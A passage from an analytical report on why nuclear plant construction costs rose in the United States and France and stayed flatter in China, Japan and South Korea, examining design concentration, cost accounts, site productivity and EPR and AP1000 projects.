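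The estimated effect of expected demand is also suspiciously large. According to the two equations, if expected demand growth falls from 4% to 3%, construction takes 43% longer and overnight cost nearly doubles. Demand forecasts fell in the same years that rules multiplied and interest rates rose, so the estimate probably includes some of their effects.

### Building many designs at once

Customization could also raise costs by overloading regulators and suppliers. A regulator that receives applications for seven designs has to review seven sets of safety questions, and a factory that makes seven kinds of steam generator can't do long production runs of any one kind.

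Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measure this with an index of design concentration, the sum of each model's squared share of the reactors under construction. The index is 1 if all the reactors are the same model and 0.25 if four models have equal shares. It averaged 0.47 in France, equivalent to about two equally common models, and 0.15 in the United States, equivalent to about six or seven.

In their main model, raising the American index to the French level shortens construction by about 17%. They found a similar but slightly smaller effect among 286 reactors in six countries. The raw averages show no such pattern. Britain had the most concentrated designs of the six and took almost nine years on average to build a reactor, while Japan had a fairly varied mix and took about four. The regression compares each country mainly with itself over time, which controls for many differences between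 countries.

The evidence supports a faster schedule, but the effect on cost is much less certain. In the main model, French-style concentration would save money by shortening construction but would also raise costs directly, and the net effect would be to lower American costs by 19%. When the model includes a separate time trend for each country, the same change raises costs by about 12%.

Building reactors in quick succession can also cause congestion. In the main model, doubling the number of reactors under construction in a country raises cost by about 13%, even after accounting for slightly shorter construction times. When a program orders many identical reactors at once, it gives up some learning, and its projects compete for workers and parts.

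### Why utilities that built their own plants paid less

Plants whose owner also acted as architect-engineer cost about 21% less than others in the same data. EDF managed construction of all its plants, so the estimate depends on comparing about 20 such American plants with the other 79 American plants. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that costs in the United States fell with experience only when the utility managed construction itself.

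Researchers disagree about why. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's explanation is that an owner that runs the project knows what the work should cost. Cantor and Hewlett suggested that experienced outside firms did learn but used their market power to keep the savings as profit. If so, recorded costs would not show that learning, because the utility's cost is the price the builder sets.

McCabe, an economist who studied the same question in 1996, blamed cost-plus contracts. A builder that charges a fee of 8% of its costs earns $80 million on a $1 billion job. If it learns to do the job for $900 million, its fee falls to $72 million. Grubler reports that McCabe also found less learning where responsibility was more widely divided between utilities and outside firms.

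Records of labor and materials could help distinguish between these explanations. If market power was the problem, experienced builders should have used fewer hours and less material while charging as much as before. If the contracts were the problem, neither hours nor materials should have fallen. Another possibility is that only large, capable utilities chose to manage construction, and they would have paid less under any arrangement.

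Grubler favors the organizational explanation for France, where EDF was both the customer and the manager of the work. Boiteux, the former EDF chief, credited this arrangement, large orders, repetition and strict cost control that extended to the food in site canteens. The French data can't confirm this explanation, though, because no French utility built reactors differently.

### Is customization a separate cause?

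Customization is often a result of unit size, regulation or industry structure. A bigger reactor needs a new design, as when EDF added a fourth steam generator to reach 1,300 megawatts. New safety rules prevent vendors from repeating an old design, and a backfit halfway through construction can make two identical plants different. An electricity industry split among dozens of utilities will order many kinds of plant even if rules and sizes never change.

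The French series let us roughly separate the effect of redesign from that of size. Average cost rose 65% from CP0 to N4. About three-fifths of that increase, measured in logarithms so that the steps add up, came at the two points where EDF moved to a larger reactor. The rest came while size stayed the same, almost all of it between CP0 and CP1, when cost rose 22%. Redesign without scaling up can therefore be expensive. But vendors may have priced the first series low to get into the market, in which case some of that 22% was a return to normal prices.

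Separating customization from regulation is harder. The added cooling system in CP1 and the double containment wall in P4 were both design changes and safety features. The N4 turbine and the choice among a dozen American architect-engineers are clearer cases of customization, since no safety rule required either.

The estimates above set a rough upper limit on how much of the American cost increase customization can explain. French levels of repetition would have lowered American costs by 9% to 14%. Shorter construction would have saved another 30%, counting only the favorable part of the design-concentration result. If every utility had also managed its own construction, the three changes together would have cut costs by about half. But American costs rose at least sevenfold, so halving the final cost would still leave an increase of more than threefold.

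As with large reactors, lost learning alone can't explain why costs climbed. For customization to raise costs, each new design has to be more expensive than the last, as most of the French ones were. American costs rose even within standard designs, so either plants with the same reactor differed greatly outside the reactor, or something other than redesign raised costs.

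## What plant cost accounts show about the causes

Most of the studies so far compare the total costs of many plants and look for variables that correlate with them. This works badly when size, rules and designs all change in the same years. For the United States, Eash-Gates and colleagues instead divided plant cost into accounts, such as engineering, concrete work and the turbine, to see which became more expensive.

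### Rising costs within four standard designs

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for four standard American designs. A common guideline from the Generation IV International Forum, an intergovernmental body that promotes new reactor types, assumes that costs fall by 6% per doubling once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of a design. All four designs had passed that threshold, so they should have become cheaper under the guideline.

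Costs rose at very different rates across reactor designs. *Modeling barriers to cost change in solar and nuclear energy technologies* (Eash-Gates, 2019), a master's thesis with an earlier version of the analysis, reports a learning rate of −31% for Westinghouse reactors with four cooling loops and −94% for those with three. The rates for Combustion Engineering and General Electric designs were about −50%. The rate for the whole fleet was −115%, so Eash-Gates concludes that standardization slowed the rise in costs but did not reverse it.

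That conclusion is shaky, because a new design starts from a single plant and goes through more doublings than the whole fleet does in the same years. Suppose costs rise fivefold for both the fleet and one design, while the fleet doubles three times and the design doubles five times. The learning rate is then −71% for the fleet but −38% for the design.

### Sixty-one accounts for one reactor

The accounts come from the Energy Economic Data Base, which the engineering firm United Engineers & Constructors compiled for the US Department of Energy and last updated in 1988. They describe a hypothetical plant with a four-loop Westinghouse reactor, built at costs typical of the time. The reactor design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, so changes in cost over those years mostly reflect how builders did the work.

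The database divides the plant's cost into 61 accounts. An account's share of the increase is its own rise divided by the rise in the total:

share of account i = (cᵢ in 1987 − cᵢ in 1976) / (total in 1987 − total in 1976)

If a plant goes from $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt and supervision goes from $50 to $200, supervision accounts for 15% of the increase.

Indirect costs made up 72% of the actual increase. The four accounts that grew most were all indirect: head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The largest direct contributor was the reactor with its steam generators. Very few accounts fell, so any savings from experience were small compared with whatever was pushing costs up.

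The 72% figure shows where the money went but not why. Some indirect costs rise with labor hours. If a crew takes twice as long to install a pipe, the owner pays for twice as many hours of supervision and twice the payroll tax, whether the crew was slow because of a new rule, a late delivery or a bad drawing.

The database's final report, quoted in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), attributed most of the increase to "activities and practices related to meeting accountability type requirements", such as regulatory reviews, inspections, tests and the checking of calculations. It also listed designs that kept changing to meet new requirements, engineers who had too little time before construction, managers preoccupied with inspectors, and low morale. This is strong testimony for the regulatory explanation from people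 who knew the plants well. But United Engineers designed and built nuclear plants, so it had a reason to blame the rules rather than its own industry.

Customization is harder to find in the accounts. Jessika Trancik, who led the MIT study, told MIT News that the cost increases point to a "lack of resilience" to varying site conditions. The article, *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, associates many of the excess costs with last-minute design changes to suit a particular site. But the study did not measure the cost of those changes, and it leaves the effect of design revisions on engineering costs to later research.

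Eash-Gates and colleagues also tried to trace the indirect costs to physical parts of the plant. If a building used 3% of the site labor, they assigned it 3% of the indirect costs tied to site labor, and they did the same for materials, factory equipment and safety-related work. The reactor system, the turbine generator and the containment building received the largest shares of the increase. The method makes this result likely because it assigns larger shares to large and expensive components. It can't show whether the containment building needed more supervision than other work with the same labor and materials.

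### Slower work on site

Workers at nuclear sites installed much less per hour over time. According to data in Eash-Gates's thesis, placing a cubic meter of concrete took about 5 hours of labor in 1976, 9 hours in 1987 and 53 hours at the two American projects of the 2010s, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by only about 14% over the same four decades. At nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

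The industry's cost guidelines did not reflect this decline. Crews at Vogtle and V.C. Summer installed steel three to four times more slowly than the guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Both projects used prefabricated wall modules that were supposed to save labor. Workers could lift a module into place quickly, but they still had to weld it and run pipes and cables through it, and the work had to pass extra quality checks.

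A survey from around 1980 found that craft workers were unproductive for about 75% of their scheduled hours. Forsyth and colleagues reproduce its breakdown of the lost hours, which leaves out time spent redoing finished work.

| Reason for lost time | Hours per 40-hour week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for materials | 6.8 | 28% |
| Overcrowded work areas | 4.6 | 19% |
| Waiting for tools | 4.3 | 18% |
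| Conflicts with other crews | 3.5 | 15% |
| Waiting for inspections | 2.6 | 11% |
| Waiting for instructions | 2.3 | 9% |
| Total | 24.1 | 100% |

A follow-up found much the same breakdown of lost time at 11 plants, even though some lost far more time than others. Inspections caused only about a ninth of the losses in the table. New rules could also have contributed to the other losses, which look like failures of management, because a backfit crowds the site and makes other crews wait. The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show which of these problems had grown since the 1960s.

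### What made the containment building more expensive

To connect costs with causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues built a detailed model of the containment building. Its shape is simple enough to measure from published drawings, and it is the largest structure that has to meet nuclear safety standards. The model adds up the costs of its materials and of the labor to install them:

C = Σ (Vᵢ / Q) × (fᵢpᵢ + wᵢ/vᵢ)

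Here V is the volume of a structure, Q is the plant's electrical capacity, f is the fraction of the volume that a material fills and p is the price of the material. The last term is the labor cost, where w is the hourly wage and v is the volume one worker installs in an hour. Halving v doubles the labor cost per cubic meter. In the thesis's data, the labor cost of placing a cubic meter of concrete rose from about $290 in 1987 to $2,360 in 2017, in constant dollars, while the cost of the concrete itself rose from $128 to $247.

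The design did not change between 1976 and 1987, but the direct cost of the containment building rose by about 25%, mainly because work was slower. The cost rose by about another 60% by 2017. By then Westinghouse had introduced the AP1000, the reactor built at Vogtle, which relies on natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency. Earlier containments had a thin steel liner attached to a concrete wall. The AP1000 needs an air gap between the steel and the concrete, so the steel must stand on its own and is almost five times as thick.

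Eash-Gates and colleagues report that this thicker steel made the largest single contribution to the later increase, 70%. Yet they attribute only about 30% of the whole increase from 1976 to 2017 to research and development, the category that includes the new design. The two figures are compatible because of how the method divides up a change in cost.

The method uses logarithms to estimate the effect of each variable separately. If a steel wall costs $20 per kilowatt, and a new design makes it four times as thick but cuts the cost per cubic meter to a quarter, the wall still costs $20. The method attributes an increase of about $28 to the thickness and an equal decrease to the cheaper steelwork. The estimated effect of a variable can therefore be large even when the cost of the part barely changed.

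The AP1000's new design allowed cheaper steel and much faster installation. For the vertical wall of the steel vessel, the thesis's data imply that extra thickness added about $29 per kilowatt, while cheaper steel saved $13 and faster work saved $17. Eash-Gates and colleagues assign all three effects to research and development, where they nearly cancel.

The thesis's cost equations and data also give separate costs for the steel and the concrete. The totals below are within 3% of those in the thesis.

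| Direct cost per kilowatt, 2017 dollars | 1976 | 1987 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel vessel or liner | $31 | $35 | $29 |
| Reinforced concrete, including the foundation | $24 | $33 | $81 |
| Total | $55 | $68 | $110 |

The steel became slightly cheaper between 1987 and 2017, although its greater thickness would have made the building much more expensive if nothing else had changed. The entire net increase in the building's cost came from reinforced concrete, even though the new building used about 11% less of it. Concrete work had become extremely slow, and the concrete contained more reinforcing steel, partly because the NRC wanted a wall that could better withstand an aircraft crash.

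The model's forecasts fit this reading. In a scenario with automated construction, the building would cost 34% less than in 2017, mainly because crews would place concrete faster. It would still cost 30% more than in 1976.

### The 30% share for safety

People often quote the study for its estimate that safety accounted for about 30% of the increase. The figure has a much narrower meaning. Eash-Gates and colleagues sorted the changes in their containment model into four causes:

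- research and development, about 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017
- interference with construction by NRC inspectors and other safety staff on site, also about 30%
- "worsening despite doing", meaning problems such as low morale and missing tools, about 40%
- outside changes, such as wages and the price of concrete, which had little net effect

The 30% therefore covers only disruption on site. It leaves out safety features in the plant's design, such as the AP1000's cooling system, and the quality-assurance programs that companies set up to satisfy the NRC, because the study counts both as research and development. Some of the low morale may also have come from constantly changing rules.

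The figure also applies only to the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3% to 4% of total plant cost in 1976 and 1987. If that cost doubles and interference causes 30% of the increase, interference adds about 1% to the cost of the plant. The study does not estimate how much interference added to the rest of the plant's cost.

The period is also a problem, because the historic rise in American costs came before 1987, while more than three-quarters of the increase in the containment's direct cost came later, when American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. The thesis separates design changes made for safety from those made for other reasons. In its breakdown, safety-related causes together account for 88% of the containment's cost increase from 1976 to 1987, 45% of the later increase and 54% overall. The published article merges the design categories, so it gives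 no comparable total.

Adding indirect costs makes the thesis's estimate almost meaningless. The total safety share from 1976 to 2017 becomes either 65% or −3%, depending on how much indirect labor the AP1000 needed. The 65% figure assumes 2.29 hours of indirect labor per hour of craft labor, as in 1987, while the −3% figure assumes 0.99 hours, from a plan for completing Vogtle. If supervision and paperwork had fallen that far, much of the saving would count as a safety effect in the model and cancel safety's earlier contribution to higher costs.

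Even the split of a single effect between causes is partly a convention, because when the evidence pointed to several causes, the thesis sometimes divided the effect equally among them. If slower work adds $30 and three causes seem responsible, each gets $10. If someone finds evidence for a fourth, each gets $7.50, though nothing about the building has changed. The 30% is best read as a rough sign that on-site inspection and compliance mattered but were not the only problem, rather than as an upper limit on the cost of regulation.

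### Two plants finished in the same year

The database's final report contains cost accounts for two versions of the same 1,144-megawatt plant entering service in 1987. One represents the median American project, which took 98 months to build and had an overnight cost of $2.529 billion, or about $2,210 per kilowatt. The other represents a small group of plants at the low end of the cost range, which Forsyth and colleagues treat as well run. It took 72 months and had an overnight cost of $1.456 billion, or about $1,270 per kilowatt.

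Figures that Forsyth and colleagues give for their model make it possible to work out where the gap lay in the original accounts.

| Cost in millions of 1987 dollars | Well-run plant | Median plant | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory equipment | 518 | 531 | 1% |
| Labor and materials on site | 387 | 656 | 25% |
| Indirect costs | 552 | 1,343 | 74% |

The owners of the two plants paid almost the same for equipment. Indirect costs made up 74% of the cost gap between the plants, nearly the same as their share of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. Both plants had to satisfy the same regulator in the same year, so high indirect costs are not by themselves evidence that regulation raised costs.

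Forsyth and colleagues also estimate who caused the gap. They add interest at 4%, which brings the total overrun to $1.31 billion. They assign 40.6% to design and management, 26.1% to construction subcontractors, 22.2% to the regulator and 11.2% to equipment suppliers. They describe this as a stylized exercise, and the results depend heavily on a few assumptions.

The largest part of the overrun, 48%, is rework. The model multiplies three factors to get the total amount of rework:

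total rework = designer's errors × builders' errors × incomplete design

Forsyth and colleagues calculate that the median plant's cost implies a total rework factor of 1.327, meaning 32.7% extra work. They then choose competence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, of 1.0 for the designer and 1.5 for the builders. These ratings give rework factors of 1.127 and 1.063. They assign the remaining factor of 1.107 entirely to the regulator, on the grounds that the NRC often ordered design changes in those years.

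The regulator's share is thus mostly whatever remains after two judgments about other people. Other ratings in the same formulas give very different results:

| Designer's rating | Builders' rating | Rework factor left for the regulator | Regulator's share of the overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.107 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.045 | About 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | None | About 2% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.327 | Nearly 60% |

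The model's results also depend on other assumptions. It sets labor productivity at the median plant to 75% of the level at the well-run plant, based on reports from Vogtle in 2020 and 2021 rather than data from the 1980s. It uses the worker survey to divide lost time among causes, but the survey recorded only what workers were waiting for. Design and management could be responsible for anywhere from 19% to 82% of that time, so the model takes the midpoint and rescales it. It attributes 9.4 months of delay to suppliers because the other mechanisms don't explain it. Its interest rate is also very low for the 1980s. At 10%, interest would make up about 36% of the overrun instead of 18%, and the causes of delay would account for more of the overrun.

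The exercise shows more convincingly that the party who receives the extra money is often not the one who caused the cost. If the reactor vendor makes a mistake in a drawing, the factory has to stop work, the crew on site waits for the part, and the owner pays them both, plus more interest to the bank. The accounts record each payment under the firm that received it, so anyone who assigned blame directly from them would blame the factory and the crew for the vendor's mistake.

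### What the gap says about each explanation

Unit size can't explain the gap, because both plants have the same capacity. But their large size could have widened it by making good management harder, since a site with thousands of workers gives a weak manager more ways to lose money.

The gap is also evidence against the claim that regulation alone set the cost, since the well-run plant met the rules for 42% less. But the two plants may have faced different rule changes. If both opened in mid-1987, the median plant started in the spring of 1979, just after Three Mile Island, and the well-run plant started in 1981, when the NRC had already issued many of its new requirements. The median plant may have had to tear out work that the well-run plant got right the first time.

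The accounts also show roughly how much costs had risen for well-run projects. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost an average of about $730 per kilowatt in 1987 dollars, according to the Energy Information Administration. The well-run plant cost about 1.7 times as much and the median plant three times as much. The two sources may not count costs the same way, but the comparison suggests that about half of the proportional increase affected even the best projects. Stricter rules, more complex plants and the general rise in construction prices are all plausible causes of that half.

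How much of the gap customization explains depends on how it is defined. The two accounts describe the same basic plant, and their nearly equal equipment costs suggest that the median project did not buy a more elaborate one. Differences in design therefore explain little of the gap. Differences in builder, site and completeness of the drawings could explain much more, and this report counts the first two as customization.

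Evidence is mixed on whether plants cost less when owners manage construction or design themselves. Forsyth and colleagues cite the Energy Information Administration's finding that overnight costs were 35% lower when the owner managed construction. They also cite a study by Jansma and Borcherding, which found savings when the owner managed construction but higher costs when it acted as its own architect-engineer. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel instead estimate a 21% saving when the owner was its own architect-engineer. Komanoff found higher costs at the six plants in his sample that utilities had both designed and built. Managing construction and designing a plant take different skills, and an owner may be good at only one of them.

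Calling the cheaper plant well run also risks hindsight bias, because the database's compilers selected it for its low cost. Some projects in that group may have had an easy site, low local wages or lucky timing with new rules.

### Why shares can't separate causes that act together

The causes of rising nuclear construction costs often multiply rather than add, which makes percentage shares harder to interpret. In the model used by Forsyth and colleagues, $100 of direct labor becomes $133 if crews either have to redo work or work slowly. If both happen, it becomes $177, because the crews also redo the work slowly. Each problem adds $33 by itself, and the remaining $11 comes from the two occurring together.

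No measurement can determine which problem caused the last $11. Forsyth and colleagues use the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory that averages each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could have appeared. This assigns about $38 to each problem. The split is fair in a mathematical sense, but it does not predict what a reform would save. Eliminating either problem alone would save $44, so the separate savings add up to $88, which is more than the $77 increase.

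The three explanations for negative learning interact. Large plants face more new rules because they take longer to build, and a custom plant needs its own engineering solution to each rule. Hardware also affects indirect costs. Klemun, a coauthor of the MIT study, points out in the doctoral thesis *Effects of hardware and soft features on the performance evolution* that a technology's physical design changes the cost of installing it, and that counting this effect can change which causes appear important.

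A plant's accounts can show that supervision cost $100 million more, but not whether simpler hardware, steadier rules or a more experienced builder would have avoided the expense. To estimate that, analysts need to compare the plant with similar reactors built under different conditions.

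## Why similar reactors cost less in some countries

Chinese companies have built reactors of about one gigawatt, close to the size of many American and French ones, for two decades without a large rise in cost. South Korea has reported falling costs, and costs in Japan stopped rising around 1980. Because the reactors are similar in size, comparing these countries with the West helps separate the effect of size from the effects of rules, suppliers and builders.

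### Chinese costs halved and then levelled off

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) collects construction costs for China's nuclear plants. Overnight costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. China had 58 reactors operating in 2024. A new one usually takes five or six years to build, about half the time a French or American reactor takes.

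Stable costs are striking given how fast Chinese nuclear capacity grew, from roughly 7 gigawatts in 2005 to 57 in 2024. That is three doublings, which would multiply costs by about 5.5 at Healey's learning rate for the United States and by 1.4 at the rate that the French audit figures imply.

Nobody publishes a series of these costs, so the team compiled one, as Liu describes in the Harvard lecture *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. They took each plant's total investment from news stories, industry reports, statistical yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that owners file with the government, using final rather than planned costs where they could. They then removed interest at an assumed 3.5% a year, adjusted for consumer price inflation and converted the costs to 2020 dollars. Where a plant had two similar reactors, they gave both the same cost.

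The assumed interest rate has little effect on the estimate of overnight cost. For a plant that takes five and a half years to build, with the average yuan borrowed for half that time, interest at the assumed 3.5% adds about 10% to the overnight cost. If the true rate were 6%, the overnight cost would be about 6% lower than Liu's estimate.

The Chinese program had three phases. Until 2005, China imported French, Canadian and Russian reactors while Chinese firms did the civil engineering and learned to make the simpler parts. From 2005, it started building about 30 reactors of two domestic models, the CNP and the CPR, both developed from French technology, and its factories began making safety-critical components. In the third phase, China moved to more advanced designs. It began building the French EPR and the American AP1000 in 2009, and after the 2011 Fukushima accident it put more weight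 on safety features and developed its own advanced model, the HPR. The first reactors of each new design cost more and took longer to build. According to *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* (Liu, 2025), the shift to advanced designs has pushed Chinese costs up.

### What a domestic supply chain can explain

Liu and colleagues think costs fell mainly because China replaced imports with its own products. Plant owners report what share of their contracts, by value, went to Chinese firms, and plants with a higher share cost less. Some Chinese-made components, such as tubes, ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. They also credit stable regulation, guaranteed electricity prices, low-interest loans to state-owned companies and confidence that demand would keep growing.

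If every part of a plant cost twice as much from abroad as from a Chinese supplier, replacing imported parts with Chinese ones would halve the cost of those parts.

| Domestic share of contract value | Cost of the plant (all-Chinese plant = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 50% | 133 |
| 75% | 114 |
| 100% | 100 |

Replacing all the imports halves the cost, which is about what happened in China. Moving from a 75% domestic share to 100% saves only another 12.5% of the original cost. This fits Liu's observation that costs in both China and South Korea seem to stabilize once the domestic share passes 75%.

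A country can replace the same import only once, so this saving is arguably a one-off and not continuing learning. Liu largely agrees, and says that cost reductions were mostly limited to the first several units. But a one-off saving explains only why costs fell, not why they then stayed level for two decades, when American and French costs had risen under similar growth.

The link between domestic content and lower costs is also only a correlation. The domestic share rose over the same years in which Chinese builders gained experience and put more reactors on each site. Liu says it's impossible to tell from the data whether Chinese parts were cheaper because of wages, larger production runs, finance or hidden subsidies. French costs rose as French firms replaced American technology, which is a reason not to read too much into domestic content. One difference is that Chinese firms began by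 making existing parts for an existing design, while French firms eventually redesigned the whole plant.

Liu looked for ordinary learning by doing and found little. Costs for the CNP model did not fall by a statistically significant amount with experience. Costs for the CPR did, but owners were also buying more Chinese parts and building four or six CPRs at a time instead of two. The construction schedules are more informative. Firms got faster at building concrete structures as they gained experience, but slower at installing equipment, which differs between models and has become more complicated. The second reactor of a pair took about as long to build as the first.

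### South Korea and Japan

South Korea also started with imported reactors and gradually took over the work. Its overnight costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008, according to unaudited utility figures that Lovering and colleagues compiled. Liu thinks Korea's experience was probably similar to China's but could not check the Korean sources.

Japan has better records. *An analysis of the historical trends in nuclear power plant construction costs* (Matsuo and Nei, 2019) uses official documents submitted by the utilities. The cost per kilowatt rose between 1975 and 1980, then did not change significantly until the Fukushima accident. The increase coincided with Japan's "improvement and standardization" programs, so standardizing did not bring immediate savings, perhaps because the improvements were expensive. Larger Japanese reactors were significantly cheaper per kilowatt, even with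 interest included, which is the opposite of what the unit-size explanation predicts.

*Better late than never, but never late is better* (Portugal-Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues) describes Japanese overnight costs as rising over the years it covers. The two accounts may be compatible, because a trend line drawn through a five-year jump and a long plateau slopes upward.

By the 1980s, Japanese workers earned about as much as workers in many Western countries, yet Japanese builders needed only about four years per reactor. Fast construction therefore does not require low wages, although low wages may well make construction cheaper.

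Portugal-Pereira and colleagues attribute the short schedules in China and Japan to strong central government, public investment and quick licensing, but they also link these conditions to limited public participation and poor safety regulation. The original construction costs also leave out later safety upgrades. After Fukushima, the owner of Japan's Hamaoka plant had to spend about ¥400 billion ($3.7 billion) to strengthen its tsunami defenses.

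### The EPR in four countries

Builders in Finland, France, China and Britain have all worked on the same basic reactor, the French EPR, which allows a closer comparison. The dates below and the costs outside China come from *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. China does not report its costs officially, so the costs for Taishan, the Chinese plant, come from *Coût du « nouveau nucléaire »* (2024) by the campaign group Greenpeace France, which cites EDF and the French audit office. The last column is based on an assumed 1,630 megawatts per reactor.

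| Plant | Construction began | Commercial operation | Early estimate | Latest cost | Latest cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 2023 | €2.3 billion | €9.6 billion (2024 prices) | €5,900 |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | Not by April 2026 | €3.2–3.3 billion | €13.2 billion (2015 prices) | €8,100 |
| Taishan 1 and 2, China | 2009 and 2010 | 2018 and 2019 | €8 billion | €12.3 billion | €3,800 |
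| Hinkley Point C 1 and 2, Britain | 2018 and 2019 | 2030 to 2032 (expected) | £17.9 billion | £35–36 billion (2015 prices) | £10,700 or more |

These costs are not strictly comparable. Greenpeace France puts Olkiluoto at €12 billion, not €9.6 billion. Liu reports 85 billion yuan for Taishan, against a plan of about 50 billion, and treats such totals as including interest, while the Flamanville figure excludes it. The Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025) puts Flamanville at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices once interest and the owner's other costs are included. The gap between Taishan and Flamanville is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

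EDF raised its cost estimate for Flamanville nine times between 2006 and 2022. The reactor joined the grid in December 2024, about 12 years late, and has since reached full power. EDF's *2025 annual results* (2026) estimate that Hinkley Point will cost £35 billion in 2015 prices and that its first reactor will start in 2030. Another year's delay would add £1 billion.

Taishan was much cheaper per kilowatt than the European plants, but it finished five years late and about 60% over budget. Each reactor took about nine years, compared with China's usual five or six. *Sizewell C*, an October 2026 report by the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, concluded that no comparable nuclear plant anywhere had been completed on time and on budget.

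Taishan 1 has also run badly. It shut down for a year from July 2021 because of problems with the metal tubes that hold its fuel, and through 2024 it was available to produce only 59% of its possible output, compared with 84% for Olkiluoto 3. Dividing each plant's cost by its availability gives about €6,400 per usable kilowatt for Taishan 1 and €7,000 for Olkiluoto 3, so most of Taishan 1's cost advantage disappears. The figure for Taishan 2, which was available 80% of the time, is about €4,700. A low construction cost is worth less if the plant often stands idle, although a few early years are a poor guide to how a reactor will perform over a life of perhaps 60 years.

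According to the National Audit Office, each EPR project adapted EDF's design to local regulations, so the reactors were not true copies. The Finnish and French owners also committed to building before their designs were mature, and Hinkley Point had only about 10% of its detailed design done when EDF approved it in 2016. Taishan started four years after Olkiluoto and two years after Flamanville, so its builders could learn from some of the problems there. Hinkley Point started later still and has become the most expensive of the four, which suggests that experience abroad doesn't help much if the design, the suppliers and the workers change.

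According to Liu, an HPR costs about $2 per watt in China and about twice as much in Pakistan. Both are the same model from a Chinese vendor, so here too the low cost in China must depend partly on something that isn't exported with the design.

### The AP1000 in China and Georgia

China built the world's first four AP1000 reactors, two at Sanmen and two at Haiyang. Construction started in 2009 and 2010, and the reactors entered commercial operation between September 2018 and January 2019, after roughly nine years each. Reliable final costs are hard to find, though first units cost more in Liu's data, as they usually do.

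At Vogtle in Georgia, workers poured the first concrete for the two reactor buildings in 2013. Unit 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, about seven years later than planned. The total cost rose from an estimated $14 billion to around $35 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

Liu lists Vogtle's cost, more than $15 per watt, alongside American overnight costs. But the plant's total cost of $35 billion divided by its 2.2 gigawatts is almost $16 per watt, so Liu's figure very likely includes interest. At the 6% real interest rate used earlier, a ten-year project that costs $15 per watt with interest has an overnight cost of about $11 per watt. That is still four to six times the $1.80 to $2.50 per watt Liu reports for recent Chinese reactors.

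Vogtle took only about a year and a half longer to build than the Chinese AP1000s, counting from the first concrete, so construction time can't account for most of the cost gap. Each month at Vogtle cost far more, partly because of the very slow concrete work described earlier. When Georgia Power (2022), the largest owner, added $646 million to its share of the forecast, it mainly blamed a longer schedule, low construction productivity, the slow handover of finished systems for testing, and support staff costs.

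The project also had cheap finance, with the federal government guaranteeing $12 billion of its loans. But WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* reports calculations that electricity from the new units will never be cheaper than the alternatives their owners could have chosen.

Before loading fuel, operators test a plant's systems at full temperature and pressure. These tests took about three months at Unit 3 in 2021 and about six weeks at Unit 4 in 2023. By then, the owner had corrected problems it found at Unit 3, trained its staff further and worked with operators of the Chinese AP1000s.

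Yet both units took almost exactly ten years and five months from first concrete to commercial operation. Either the learning came too late to shorten Unit 4's total construction time, or Unit 4 lost time while crews concentrated on Unit 3. The $35 billion covers both reactors, so it doesn't show how much less the second one cost.

### Building again after a long pause

Vogtle's new reactors were the first built from scratch in the United States in more than 30 years (Axios, *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations*, 2024). France did not start building any power reactors between 1991 and 2007. Engineers and welders retired in those years, and suppliers lost practice in meeting nuclear quality standards. The Cour des comptes criticized the French authorities for being slow to recognize that the industry had lost technical skills and its culture of quality.

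Costs rose much more after France paused reactor construction than they had during the increase that made the country famous for negative learning. From the first French series to the N4s, the last reactors before the pause, costs rose by a factor of only about 1.65. The N4s cost an average of about €1,700 per kilowatt in 2010 euros, including engineering. Flamanville 3, built after the pause, cost about €7,700 per kilowatt in 2010 euros, or 4.5 times as much.

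Size explains little of this jump, since the EPR is only 12% larger than the N4. Lost skill is a plausible cause, but much else changed too. Flamanville was a single reactor of a new design, built from unfinished drawings, and the Cour des comptes reports that the technical and regulatory standards for EPRs have changed frequently.

Taishan gives a rough idea of how much time the new design itself added, because Chinese builders had been building reactors steadily. The EPR took them three or four years longer than their usual reactors. EDF's P'4 series, its last before the N4, took an average of seven and a half years. Adding three and a half years for a new design gives 11, but Flamanville took 17 just to reach the grid. Lost skill, changing standards and the unfinished design are possible causes of the remaining delay of about six years.

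A pause in building can't explain why American and French costs first rose, though. In the 1970s and 1980s, both countries had dozens of reactors under construction and a large, experienced workforce.

### How far to trust the Chinese figures

State-owned companies supplied much of the information behind the Chinese cost figures, and they have reasons to look efficient. French auditors examined EDF's accounts, and their figures cut the best-known estimate of the French cost increase by about half. An audit could change the Chinese figures just as much. Liu says that costs checked by a third party are basically impossible to get anywhere, which is an overstatement given the French audit.

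If companies always understated their costs by 30%, the reported costs would be too low but would still show the right trend. To create a false trend, they would have to hide a growing share. Construction times have also stayed short, and these are much harder to disguise because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the dates. The sources also report failures, such as the overrun at Taishan. However, growing subsidies to state-owned suppliers could make rising costs look flat, and nothing in the public record rules this out.

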